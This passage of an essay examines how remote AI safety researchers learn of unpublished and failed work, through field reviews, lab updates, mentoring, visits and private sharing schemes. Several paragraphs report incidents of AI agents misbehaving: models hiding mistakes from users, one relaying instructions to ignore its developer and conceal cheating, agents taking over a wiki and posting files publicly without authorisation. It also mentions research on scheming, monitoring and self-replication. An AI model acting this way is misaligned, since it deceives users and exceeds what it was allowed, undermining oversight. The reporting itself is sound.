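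Even a good agenda describes intentions, which can change within months. In a job advert for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, OpenAI describes its alignment team as fast-moving and says the team's priorities change with the evidence, the risks and the organisation's needs. The person hired will help with important priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner", so a problem can be on OpenAI's internal list while nobody there is working on it. If the same problem appeared on a public list, a remote researcher would probably assume someone at OpenAI was working on it and leave it alone.

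### Field reviews since 2022

Someone who wants to know what the whole field is doing needs a field review. In August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland posted an overview on LessWrong of what the groups and individuals in technical alignment were doing and why. The first annual *Shallow review* followed in 2023 with about 200 links. The 2024 edition had about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800.

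Arb estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year, which alone would have increased the number of links from 300 to about 360. Most of the increase must have come from searching more thoroughly and adding new sections. The 2024 edition therefore probably missed more than half of what the newer method would have found, so anyone who used it to check whether an idea was new was more likely to overlook existing work than they realized.

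The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb collected over 3,000 links, including every Alignment Forum post and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. It used language models for a first sort, found that the models systematically missed things, and then went through the material by hand. It divided the field into about 70 research agendas and spent about two hours on each. Ten friends commented on a draft of about 80 pages, and Arb asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew.

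Arb calls the review shallow because two hours is so little time. Its more serious limit is that Arb used only public information, which left out Discord servers and what Arb calls "gdoc samizdat", after the banned writing that Soviet readers passed from hand to hand. Arb tried to include early ideas that nobody had written up properly, but admits that it mostly failed. The review also excludes policy, security and misuse. It saves Lucía weeks of searching for information she could in principle have found herself, but doesn't give her access to any of the conversations Tom hears.

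For many agendas, Arb also guesses how many people work on them, in full-time equivalents.

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Adjusting current models by training on their output | Over 500 |
| Filters and monitors that block harmful behaviour in use | Over 100 |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | 10–100 |
| Getting safe work out of models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
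| Testing whether models scheme against their supervisors | 30–60 |
| Testing whether models can copy themselves | 10–20 |

These guesses are good enough to show that the first row is crowded and the last isn't. They are too rough to rank the middle rows, where the upper end of some ranges is ten times the lower end. Still, a newcomer who believed that hundreds of people were testing models for self-replication would correct an important mistake in a minute.

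### Names and failures

A field review is probably more valuable for showing readers whom to ask than for its summaries. Lucía could write a similar summary herself by reading a few papers, but she would have much more trouble finding the right people to ask. Arb says that one purpose of the review is to help readers find "who to talk to for actual information".

The entry on lie detection names one group, Cadenza, and 17 people, including Sam Marks at Anthropic and Neel Nanda and Lewis Smith at Google DeepMind. Elsewhere in the review, Arb lists a test set for lie detectors, an Anthropic study of several detection methods and a DeepMind paper on the difficulty of evaluating such detectors. This is a very good start for someone with no contacts. The review doesn't mention that the non-profit in Tom's building has spent two months on better training data, because the non-profit published nothing.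 But one of the 17 people may have heard about that work, and Lucía can now write to them.

Listed researchers may not answer a stranger. The laser builders Collins studied rarely got their know-how by writing to people they didn't know. Lists of names also go out of date faster than one might expect. Arb lists Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni under chain-of-thought monitoring, but both were among the researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026. They probably still know as much about the subject as anyone, but they can't describe OpenAI's current work.

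A list of failed work is useful because outsiders often can't find out why a project has stopped producing papers. The researchers may have given up or changed topic, or they may be busy with something large. Arb has a "Graveyard" for agendas it knows to be inactive, and a separate list of organisations that are active but, to its knowledge, have no public safety output that year. For most agendas without output, it sent a few emails asking the people involved whether it had missed something, so readers don't each have to ask.

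The Graveyard has only three entries, though, including half of Meta's research group FAIR, and gives no reasons for any of them. An idea may be abandoned because it was wrong, because the money ran out or because its only supporter took another job, and a reader thinking of reviving it needs to know which. Published criticism would help, but Arb found technical critiques fairly rare and thinks its own coverage of them is "severely lacking". Failures smaller than a whole agenda, such as the non-profit's two months on training data, don't appear, which is to be expected at two hours per entry.

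### How old an annual review gets

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by mid-November. If the next one has the same cut-off date as the last, it isn't late, but a reader in November 2026 is using a list that stops a year earlier.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how outdated each edition becomes. Suppose an edition comes out a month after its cut-off and is replaced a year later, so that its information is between one and 13 months old while it is the newest. If research directions have a half-life of 18 months (an assumption, as before), the share of listed directions that well-informed people have dropped rises from 4% to 39% over that year, and averages about 23%. A reader who also follows the forums would be more up to date.

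A more frequent review would fix some of that, but people have to do the work, and 70 entries at two hours each take 140 hours, not counting the collecting and sorting. Arb expects the field to eventually grow too big for anyone to compile the list by hand, even with help from language models. It tried letting AI revise the categories and found the results poor. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the next attempt might go better, but it would still miss work that nobody has posted.

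### Updates in the style of a lab meeting

Research updates reach readers sooner than agendas or field reviews but cover less. Anthropic's interpretability team has published its *Circuits Updates* since at least 2023. It describes them as developing ideas, some of which will become papers, and minor points it probably won't ever write a paper about. It asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This lets the team publish ideas that may be wrong, on the understanding that readers won't cite them as established results.

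Google DeepMind's interpretability team started its own series of research updates in 2024 and credited Anthropic's as the inspiration. The team wanted to share work that would interest others but "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". The first update had seven short pieces. The team tried to state its confidence in each and said it expected some to be wrong.

A remote researcher could rarely get some of these pieces any other way. One describes, in a paragraph, a failed attempt to test sparse autoencoders on Tracr models, small networks that researchers build from a known program so that they can check an interpretation against it. The team ran into several difficulties and came to suspect that the kind of compressed model it wanted might be very hard to make. Another piece covers the software the team had built to record and change a model's internal activity, and the problems it had met.

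DeepMind's series has been less regular than the one it was modeled on. The second update, a March 2025 report on sparse autoencoders, came about 11 months after the first and was closer to a full study.

OpenAI also started a blog in December 2025, for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". The opening post, *Hello World*, compares it to a lab notebook and says it will contain work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. In *Announcing*, a forum post about the blog, an OpenAI researcher wrote that on joining in January they had found more safety research inside the company than expected, but it "didn't really have a place to go". Much of it was too short or informal for the main blog, and most OpenAI researchers weren't on LessWrong. This supports the view that inconvenience, as well as secrecy, keeps results inside a lab. If so, a blog with a low bar for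 publication is an easy and sensible remedy.

OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* may have a higher bar than Anthropic's, since OpenAI promises rigour and technical soundness in every post, whereas Anthropic's standard is closer to that of a remark at a lab meeting. OpenAI describes the posts as informal updates on the blog's index page, but they include a long essay by Pachocki and a method for finding the conversations most worth checking in a safety evaluation.

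Smaller organisations use the format too. Arb's list of 2025 outputs includes an update from AISI on its attempts to catch models that deliberately underperform, a July update from a group called Aether, and a progress report on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Reading all such updates means following a dozen websites, and each update covers only what one team chose to write down.

### What the updates leave out

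Even people who set out to share early work hold some of it back, most obviously because they plan to publish it in a paper. In its first update, DeepMind mentioned a new design for sparse autoencoders that seemed a moderate improvement, and told readers to wait for the paper. This is still more helpful than saying nothing, since someone planning to work on the old design could decide to wait.

Public updates also often omit work on a lab's own best models. The June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* contained a single item, the turn-averaged autoencoder of Der and colleagues. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, on a public model from another company. They mention that the team had tried other ways of making transcripts easier to study, "with varying degrees of success", but give only one example. The failed attempts would have been at least as useful to outsiders. The omissions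 may have an innocent explanation, such as lack of space, and fellows working on a public model can share more than staff working on Claude.

Companies have the strongest reasons to withhold information when their models misbehave. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released six reports on models that had acted in unexpected or unauthorised ways, and said it would publish more regularly. The reports describe, for example, models that hid mistakes from users and one that passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI warned that the reports did not cover every known case or show how common such behaviour was.

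OpenAI's announcement followed a case it had not disclosed. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew. OpenAI replied that this wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Even if both points were right, outside researchers need to hear about repeated cases as well as new ones to estimate how often agents do such things. If a company reports only new kinds of behaviour, the behaviour will look rarer than it is.

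### Evidence that any of this works

A good test of these remedies would measure whether people read them, reuse what they find, change their projects and learn of developments sooner. The evidence here is limited to a handful of cases.

The clearest example is an exchange between Anthropic and DeepMind in early 2024. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder, some of its features never become active, and these dead features are wasted. In its January update, Anthropic suggested reviving them by adding a term to the training objective. DeepMind tried this and found it worked less well than the existing method, which resets dead features from time to time. The team then scaled the new term by the proportion of dead features, which made it competitive but not enough of an improvement to justify switching. DeepMind also considered a longer list of suggestions in Anthropic's February update,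 adopting one change to a default setting and rejecting the rest.

All this took only a few months, and none of it would have justified a paper. Other people training autoencoders that spring could have skipped the same tests. However, both teams belonged to frontier labs and had the staff to check each other's notes. The exchange shows that updates are useful to well-connected experts, who may need them least. The format also has a weakness, because someone who finds Anthropic's January note today, but not DeepMind's reply, gets advice that another team has already tested and declined to follow.

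Public dates show the delay in a few cases. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is a version of a document written for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier. Its acknowledgements list 19 people for discussions and comments, mostly from Anthropic but also including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. OpenAI's reports on misbehaviour took longer. One, about 11 months after the event, described a model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite it. Another, about five months after the event, described a group of agents that shared files on the public internet in April 2026. No such figure exists for material that was never released, so the typical lag for all internal documents must be longer than these cases suggest.

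Readership is harder to judge. The post by evhub has a score of 416 from readers' votes and 100 comments, so it found an audience. Lucía can read those comments, but she can't read margin comments on a private draft. The score and comment count don't measure whether anyone acted differently after reading the post. A technical note on autoencoders presumably reaches far fewer people.

DeepMind's March 2025 report changed some minds, though people often missed its qualifications. A training programme such as MATS could find out more by asking its fellows what they had read before choosing a project and whether it had made them drop an idea. That would take a few minutes per fellow and provide better evidence than any of the evidence above.

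### The cost of reading it all

Arb calls its own review "still too long to read" and recommends the website or the spreadsheet instead. Reading the 800 links behind it would take much longer, about 267 hours at 20 minutes each, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Most papers take more than 20 minutes to understand.

Tom doesn't read them all either. If he and nine colleagues each skim a tenth and mention the best ones at lunch, each spends about 27 hours and hears something about everything. Lucía would need ten times as long for the same coverage. This example exaggerates the gap, since no office divides its reading so neatly and a colleague's two-sentence summary can be wrong, but she is still at a disadvantage. Publishing more updates only adds to the backlog of someone who already has more than she can read.

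Lucía needs much less time to use Arb's review once she knows what she is looking for. Its 800 links cover about 70 agendas, so the average agenda has around 11, which she could skim in an afternoon. She has already chosen lie detectors, so the review is well worth her time. It is much less useful to a student who has not chosen a topic and has no one to say which three agendas are worth an afternoon.

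Language models could partly replace that colleague, though Arb's experience suggests some caution. The models it used in 2025 systematically missed relevant work, and Arb noticed only because people checked. Newer models should do this better, and they could also watch the dozen websites and report only what concerns lie detectors. But they would still have only public information, so they couldn't add that a researcher has privately lost faith in their own impressive paper.

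### Proposed norms for sharing

More documents would also burden readers less if they could tell quickly how far to trust each one. In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code for this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that ordinary publication habits are not good enough because safety researchers have to show that something bad won't happen, which needs stronger evidence than showing that a model can do something.

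The code has eight principles, a rubric for scoring papers against them and a procedure for deciding what is too dangerous to release. It also defines four levels of disclosure, meant to reconcile openness with safety and commercial secrets. These levels are the most relevant part for remote researchers, because labs now often choose between publishing a full paper and publishing nothing. With a recognised way to disclose only part of its findings, Maya's lab might at least announce that detectors had failed on a newer model, without describing the model.

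Navaie supports the case with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

Navaie coded just ten papers, and did so alone, so the numbers are only indicative. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval Navaie uses is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For ten papers this is about 28%, and Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second person checking the coding, is under way. If it also found no independent verification in 30 papers, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

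The measure may be too harsh, though. People usually replicate a paper after it comes out, so the paper can't cite their work. Nanda's replication of Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders is visible only because his comment appeared alongside it. A fairer count would include later replications. Even so, Navaie has probably identified a real shortage that remote researchers could help with. Repeating a published experiment on an open model requires no lab access or invitation, and the result is useful even if the researcher is unknown in Berkeley.

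Strict norms could also do harm, because informal notes, like those shared in a lab meeting, would score badly on almost any rubric for rigour. If funders or conferences demanded high scores for all work, teams might stop posting such notes and go back to sharing them only with friends. Navaie's code has tiers of applicability, which might protect early work if the lowest tier requires little more than an honest label.

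The larger obstacle is that whoever adopts such a code first takes on the burden alone. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that institutions would have to solve. OpenAI makes a similar point about reports of misbehaving models. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company is quoted as saying that the industry has no explicit standard for what developers should disclose, and it offers its own framework as a first step. It plans to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until then, employees flag cases and OpenAI's senior safety and alignment staff decide which to investigate further, so outsiders depend on the company's judgement of its own failures.

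## Office hours, remote mentoring, visits and restricted sharing

Lucía could read every agenda, review and update that mentions lie detectors and still not know whether somebody has already tried her next idea. People write to answer the questions they expect, and hers depend on the details of her project. In a conversation, she can ask whether anyone is already working on it, whether it has failed before and whether it rests on a mistake.

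### Fifteen minutes with a lab employee

In this invented example, Maya holds office hours for an hour each week, taking video calls from people she doesn't know. Lucía books 15 minutes and sends a paragraph in advance. Her linear probe misses many of the lies in her test set, so she plans to spend two months collecting better training data.

Maya first asks how Lucía decided which answers were lies. Lucía had counted every false answer as a lie, including the model's honest mistakes, so the probe may be working better than it seems. Maya has given away nothing confidential. She could have posted this ordinary advice on a forum, but Lucía wouldn't have looked for it because she didn't know she had made a mistake.

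Next, Lucía asks whether anyone has tried better training data. Maya has heard from a friend that the non-profit in Tom's building tried this and it didn't work. Her contract with the lab probably doesn't cover a friend's work at another organisation, but the friend may have been speaking in confidence. Maya therefore offers to introduce Lucía to the friend, who can decide how much to tell her.

Lucía's last question is whether such detectors work on the lab's newest model. Maya can't tell her that they don't. Even refusing to answer can reveal something. Suppose Lucía thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab has found a failure. She also thinks Maya would decline to answer 90% of the time if it had, and 30% of the time if it hadn't. After a refusal, the probability of a failure is

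(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

If Maya declines every question about unreleased models, even those with harmless answers, Lucía's estimate stays at 30%. A careful employee would follow that rule, especially after the firings at OpenAI. The exact limits on what employees can share depend on each company's contracts and policies.

Lucía got the most useful news from the non-profit, through Maya's introduction. People at non-profits and universities can usually speak more freely than lab staff, so they would be at least as useful to someone setting up office hours, even if lab staff attracted more bookings.

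### The price of an answer

Two months of full-time work is about 320 hours. If a 15-minute call has a 5% chance of persuading Lucía to drop a doomed project of that length, it saves her 16 hours on average. Even a 1% chance saves about three hours. These chances are guesses, but the call doesn't have to succeed often to be worthwhile.

Office hours benefit Lucía but take up Maya's time. At four calls a week, Maya would talk to almost 200 people a year, many of them with ideas she couldn't help with. An employer or funder that wanted office hours to last would probably have to count them as part of the job.

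A looser arrangement is a public list of people willing to answer questions. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* is a forum post from about September 2022 whose writer suggested such a list to a reader who had started doing research a few days earlier. The reader wanted feedback mainly to avoid "totally useless" directions. The writer also advised messaging people and letting them decide whether they had time, since many would answer a polite question. However, the writer had only recently got a grant to work in the field and gave no figures on replies.

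The reader kept a running log of the research in a Slack channel, where a mentor could read it and comment at any time. This avoids scheduling calls across time zones and lets a mentor notice mistakes the researcher hasn't asked about. But the reader didn't know whom to invite. A fixed office hour that anyone could book would have solved that problem, because a newcomer wouldn't need to know the mentor already.

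### Remote mentoring

Mentoring schemes offer fewer people much more contact. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) matches newcomers with experienced researchers for three-month, part-time projects online. Its spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May and offered more than 130 projects, up from 46 a year earlier. SPAR described it as the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far.

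SPAR mentors choose their mentees. Some want particular skills, but SPAR doesn't require research experience and says many successful mentees had none. Mentees typically work five to 20 hours a week. The spring 2026 mentors came from Google DeepMind, the UK's AISI, Apollo Research, MIRI and many other places.

SPAR had 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or about four per project, according to what appears to be a copy of the website of Kairos, which runs the programme. SPAR says mentors can commit two to ten hours a week. At two hours, a mentor with four mentees has half an hour a week for each. Over 13 weeks, the mentor's total is 26 hours, enough for 104 office-hour calls of 15 minutes. Half an hour a week with the same mentor is better for learning how to do research, but someone who only needs to know whether an idea has failed before might get the answer in one call.

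Much of the information probably comes from the projects. A mentor who proposes one has presumably considered what others are doing, so the mentee is less likely to repeat known work than someone choosing alone. Anyone can also read the list of more than 130 projects without applying. It shows what many working researchers currently want help with, and it is more up to date than an annual field review.

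Joining would be a less obvious choice for Lucía, who already has a project. She would have to find a mentor interested in lie detectors or spend up to half her working week on something else, but she would have someone to turn to with questions for three months and perhaps for years afterwards. A remote place at MATS could give her a similar contact. AI Safety Camp, which the writer of the 2022 post recommended to the newcomer, is another such programme.

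The evidence on what participants gain is mostly about their careers. SPAR says past participants have published at the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICML, won cash prizes at its closing event, found jobs in AI safety and formed lasting collaborations with their mentors. It gives no percentages, and mentors presumably pick people who would have done fairly well anyway. Only the lasting collaborations suggest that participants keep getting news, and they don't show what mentors told them. Publications don't show this either, since a participant could publish a good paper without hearing about any failed experiments, or learn in the first week that an idea was hopeless and publish nothing.

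A programme could measure directly what information fellows gain by asking them, before and after the three months, which unpublished results they know of, who else is working on their problem, and whether a conversation has made them change or abandon a plan. To separate the effect of mentoring from that of selection, it could ask the same questions of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### Strangers in the same room

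Conversation might add little if everyone involved has a good written summary. The best test of this is *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, for which Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with Harvard Medical School on an $800,000 grant competition for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three identical evening events in early 2012.

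The organisers randomly divided the 402 participants among rooms of 28 to 43 people. Each person had a poster saying what they wanted to find out, why it mattered and what they needed. For 45 minutes half the room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards, all the participants received a booklet with every poster and everyone's contact details. They could therefore read about ideas from every room, but during the poster session they had only been able to discuss them with people in their own room.

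Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 later applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who attended the same evening in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues put the increase at 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%. The sessions produced about eight more joint applications than expected. With numbers this small, the estimate is very imprecise. The increase was 0.12 percentage points with a standard error of 0.07, so the true effect could be close to zero.

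Shared interests seemed to matter, as 11 of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 others. At the Paris campus, by contrast, the clearest effect was on laboratories with different interests. Perhaps people can find a useful colleague in their own subject within 90 minutes but need longer to find something in common with someone from a different subject.

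The participants already worked for the same university and its hospitals, mostly in the same city, and could search an online directory of researchers. If spending an evening in the same room still helped them, people in Tom's building may know less about each other than Lucía imagines.

But Boudreau and colleagues measured applications, not what anyone learned, and two people might apply together because they got on well. Reviewers also scored the same-room applications no higher than the others, so there is no sign that these conversations led to better proposals.

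Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, provide stronger evidence that short conversations pass on knowledge. In their experiment at a sales company, some workers discussed their techniques with a randomly chosen partner in short meetings. Their average revenue rose substantially, both during the experiment and afterwards. Pairs who were paid for higher joint sales did better only while the payments lasted, which suggests that the first group had learned something and not just worked harder. Unlike salespeople, who can try a colleague's technique the same afternoon, researchers may need months to find out whether a tip was any good.

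### A cancelled conference

Hurricane Isaac led the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to begin. The programme was already public, so researchers knew who would have met. *Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, used the programme to estimate how many collaborations the cancellation prevented.

They compared the meeting with another large political science conference that went ahead that April. Let *A* be the share of people on the New Orleans programme who later wrote a paper with someone else on it, and *M* the same share for the other conference. The effect of the cancellation is then approximately

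(*A* in 2012 − *A* in earlier years) − (*M* in 2012 − *M* in earlier years)

Subtracting the change in *M* removes anything that affected political scientists in general that year, and leaves a fall of 1.6 percentage points. After accounting for differences between individuals, Campos and colleagues estimated a fall of 2.4 points, or about 16%. They excluded papers by people who were already presenting together.

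The fall was clear only for collaborations between different institutions. It was also large among people whose papers shared a broad theme, although less certain when the analysis covered only those who would definitely have attended. Being assigned to the same session made no detectable difference. Much of a conference's value may therefore come from meetings the organisers didn't plan.

The cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published. Some may have found other co-authors instead, though the evidence is weak. Collaborations between people on the cancelled programme appeared in slightly lower-ranked journals, by about five places on average, than those between people whose conference took place.

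An earlier analysis of the same cancellation, which Campos and colleagues cite, is more directly relevant to information gaps. Papers on the cancelled programme became less likely to be cited within two years. Some people who would have heard about those papers in New Orleans apparently never found them or found them later.

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, reached similar conclusions from studying a series of research conferences. Attendees who had never worked with anyone else there became more likely to do so. The benefits were greater for junior researchers, people based nearer the venue and those with existing ties to the conference. Lucía is a junior researcher but has neither of the other two advantages.

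### What email changed

Some evidence on contact at a distance comes from BITNET, an early computer network that gave American universities email, mailing lists and file transfer in the 1980s. Universities joined in different years, so *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) could compare pairs of universities before and after both had a connection. The study used 16,495 papers published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991, and covered the 270 American universities that appeared in them.

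Once both universities in a pair had joined, they were about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. There was no increase when only the first had joined, or in the years before both had connected. If universities had simply joined while becoming more collaborative, there should have been some increase after the first one joined. Agrawal and Goldfarb still couldn't rule out every other explanation, because universities chose when to join.

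Universities with mid-level research funding benefited most. When one of them and a top university were both connected, the chance that they would collaborate rose by 133%. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let them divide the work, for example with one running an experiment and the other analysing the data. A similar arrangement could help Lucía, who might test a method on public models for a team with no time to do so.

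Among these pairs, the increase was several times greater for universities close together, such as MIT and Northeastern in the Boston area, than for those far apart. Email seems to have worked best for people who could also meet. Agrawal and Goldfarb couldn't tell whether research output grew overall, because they counted papers in a fixed set of journals with limited space.

Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) later found, in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, that BITNET increased patents as well as papers. Inventors connected to universities took out substantially more patents after the network arrived, mainly with new teams, so it helped people start collaborations as well as maintain existing ones.

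But BITNET gave people a tool they had lacked, whereas Lucía already has email and video calls, so another chat platform would do little for her. She needs someone who has a reason to answer her, and a mentoring scheme can provide such a person.

### Whether a short visit pays

On a visit like the physicist's two weeks at ARC, Lucía could meet the non-profit's researchers over lunch and watch them build a detector, though the visit may not be worth the cost.

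If flights and two weeks in Berkeley cost her $5,000 and she lives on a grant of $4,000 a month, the visit costs $7,000, including half a month of her time. A wasted two-month project costs $8,000. If preventing one such project were the only benefit, the visit would need about an 88% chance of doing so to pay for itself, which seems too much to expect from two weeks of informal conversations.

The visit is worth more if she keeps in touch with the people she meets. With a 30% chance each year that they will save her from a wasted project, the expected saving over three years is 0.9 × $8,000, or $7,200. All these figures are assumptions, and she would probably get some work done in Berkeley too. But they show why a visit is a poor way to get one piece of news and a much better way to start relationships. The Paris study supports using visits to start relationships, since separating laboratories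 had no clear effect on whether they worked together.

A host can improve the odds by arranging introductions. Lucía could bring a page answering the three questions from the Harvard posters and ask for 20 minutes each with people who work on related problems. Visiting during a conference that brings together people from several cities would be even better.

Visits also exclude people who can't get a visa, leave a child for two weeks or pay in advance. What visitors learn goes out of date, so if nobody writes to Lucía after she returns to Montevideo, she will soon be as far behind as before.

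### New hubs

Funders could pay for more local offices instead of sending people to Berkeley. Supporters of new hubs imagine shared workplaces for independent researchers, young organisations and employees of organisations based elsewhere. These would particularly help mid-career people, who can't easily move their families. Supporters also hope more hubs would bring more varied opinions, as they already see differences between the priorities of researchers in Britain and the Bay Area.

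They acknowledge that running an office well is expensive and takes a lot of time from people who could do other useful work. An office is also hard to justify in a city with few researchers, though the lack of an office may be why there are so few. Hubs could also draw people away from places where being together makes them more productive. One forum commenter recalled that MIRI had considered leaving the Bay Area for Bellingham, a cheaper city in Washington state, but quietly gave up because the existing community was too important.

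Whether a new hub would narrow the information gap depends on its links to the old ones. Suppose each of ten researchers in a Montevideo office has a 5% chance of hearing that a particular method has failed, independently of the others, and tells everyone who does not know. The chance that the office finds out is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Lucía's chance would rise from 5% to 40%. But if none of the ten has any contact outside Uruguay, the office has no chance of hearing about it. If all ten rely on the same friend in Berkeley, the office's chance stays close to 5%. The members would still benefit from hearing about each other's work, criticising drafts and sharing the reading, but they wouldn't learn much more about what people in Berkeley had kept to themselves.

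A new hub's most valuable members might be remote employees of organisations elsewhere, because they attend those organisations' meetings. The hub could also pay for exchange visits with older hubs, or hold a weekly call in which each office reports failed projects. These measures would cost much less than moving everybody.

Without such links, the office would create a small group of well-connected people in Montevideo but do little to narrow the gap with Berkeley. A researcher in another Uruguayan city would be outside two hubs instead of one. Exclusive circles can form in new places too. One commenter found Boston less hierarchical than the Bay Area, where access to the best offices marked people as elite, but expected some of the same behaviour once a particular office opened near Boston.

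### A private place to ask

Some questions aren't safe to ask in open office hours or on a public forum. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* gives the example of an independent researcher whose safety project touches on a little-known way to make models more capable. The researcher finds no related safety work, but can't tell whether nobody has tried the idea, others have kept their work quiet, or the search missed something. Asking in public might draw attention to the dangerous method. The writer had dropped a few research directions because of this difficulty.

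The post proposed a shared system that would be easy to submit to but hard to get permission to read. A researcher could send in anything from a question to a paper with its data and code, and set a minimum level of access for each part. Readers would need approval and sign confidentiality agreements. A few highly trusted people would see nearly everything, watch for new submissions and tell researchers what they needed to know. For example, if two people had submitted the same idea, one of these coordinators could put them in touch.

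Permissions would have to account for competition as well as trust, because a company wouldn't want even a very senior employee of a rival to read its work. Employers might also worry that someone who had read confidential material could no longer work freely on similar products. The writer recognised that a safe place for risky research could encourage more of it, but thought it would mostly encourage the people who had been most careful about publishing.

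The writer then asked roughly a dozen people in the field. They thought the system might be useful if it became popular, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. Nobody was enthusiastic about coordinating it. The writer also expected that employees of large organisations wouldn't submit anything they couldn't publish openly, which would leave out much of the information outsiders most want. Paying trusted experts to run the system would take them away from research. The writer concluded that the proposal didn't fill the gap well.

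A smaller service might be easier to staff. One trusted person could keep a confidential list of current and failed projects at organisations willing to contribute. Lucía would describe her plan and learn only whether it closely matched a listed project and whether that project's owner was willing to talk. Someone could still uncover secrets by describing many plans, so the keeper would have to limit the number of questions and ask for the owner's consent before confirming a match. Labs might refuse to take part, but non-profits have less to lose by sharing.

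### Opening a consortium to outsiders

One reader of the 2022 post thought the writer had given up too easily. The reader argued that the field still had a coordination problem, even if individual researchers might not need the system for their own work. The reader preferred a simpler design, with one private space for documents and discussion run by a safety lab or a consortium of labs. Outsiders would sign a confidentiality agreement, promise not to compete and accept restrictions on publishing. They would receive no salary and report to nobody. The labs' main costs would be lawyers and software.

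The reader was sure that people would use it because three of them had been frustrated enough to write about the problem. That is weak evidence, since writing a post takes much less effort than vetting members or answering their questions. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows that labs will share some secrets with each other, and METR's work shows that they will sometimes let outsiders see internal material, but neither gives independent researchers open-ended access.

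The proposer also said it might be hard to find enough members. Academics and doctoral students need to publish, so independent researchers might be the only people free to join. The proposer doubted that many of them could do strong research, so their contribution might not justify the extra risk of a leak. A consortium could do better than a single lab, because staff at all its member organizations would benefit even if few outsiders joined.

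A consortium becomes less secure as it grows, by the same arithmetic that makes a well-linked hub better informed. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 members (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 63% with 100. Giving each member access to less material would reduce the damage from a leak, but it would also make the consortium less useful. A lab would probably start with a small group and withhold its most valuable secrets.

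The people best placed to choose that group would be the well-connected researchers who already decide who gets drafts, and they would probably ask applicants for a recommendation from someone they trusted. Tom could get one from a colleague in his building. Lucía might need to spend three months on a remote mentoring project before anyone could vouch for her. If she got in, she could read about failed attempts that she would otherwise have repeated, but she might need the labs' permission to publish her own results or to warn another researcher in Montevideo.
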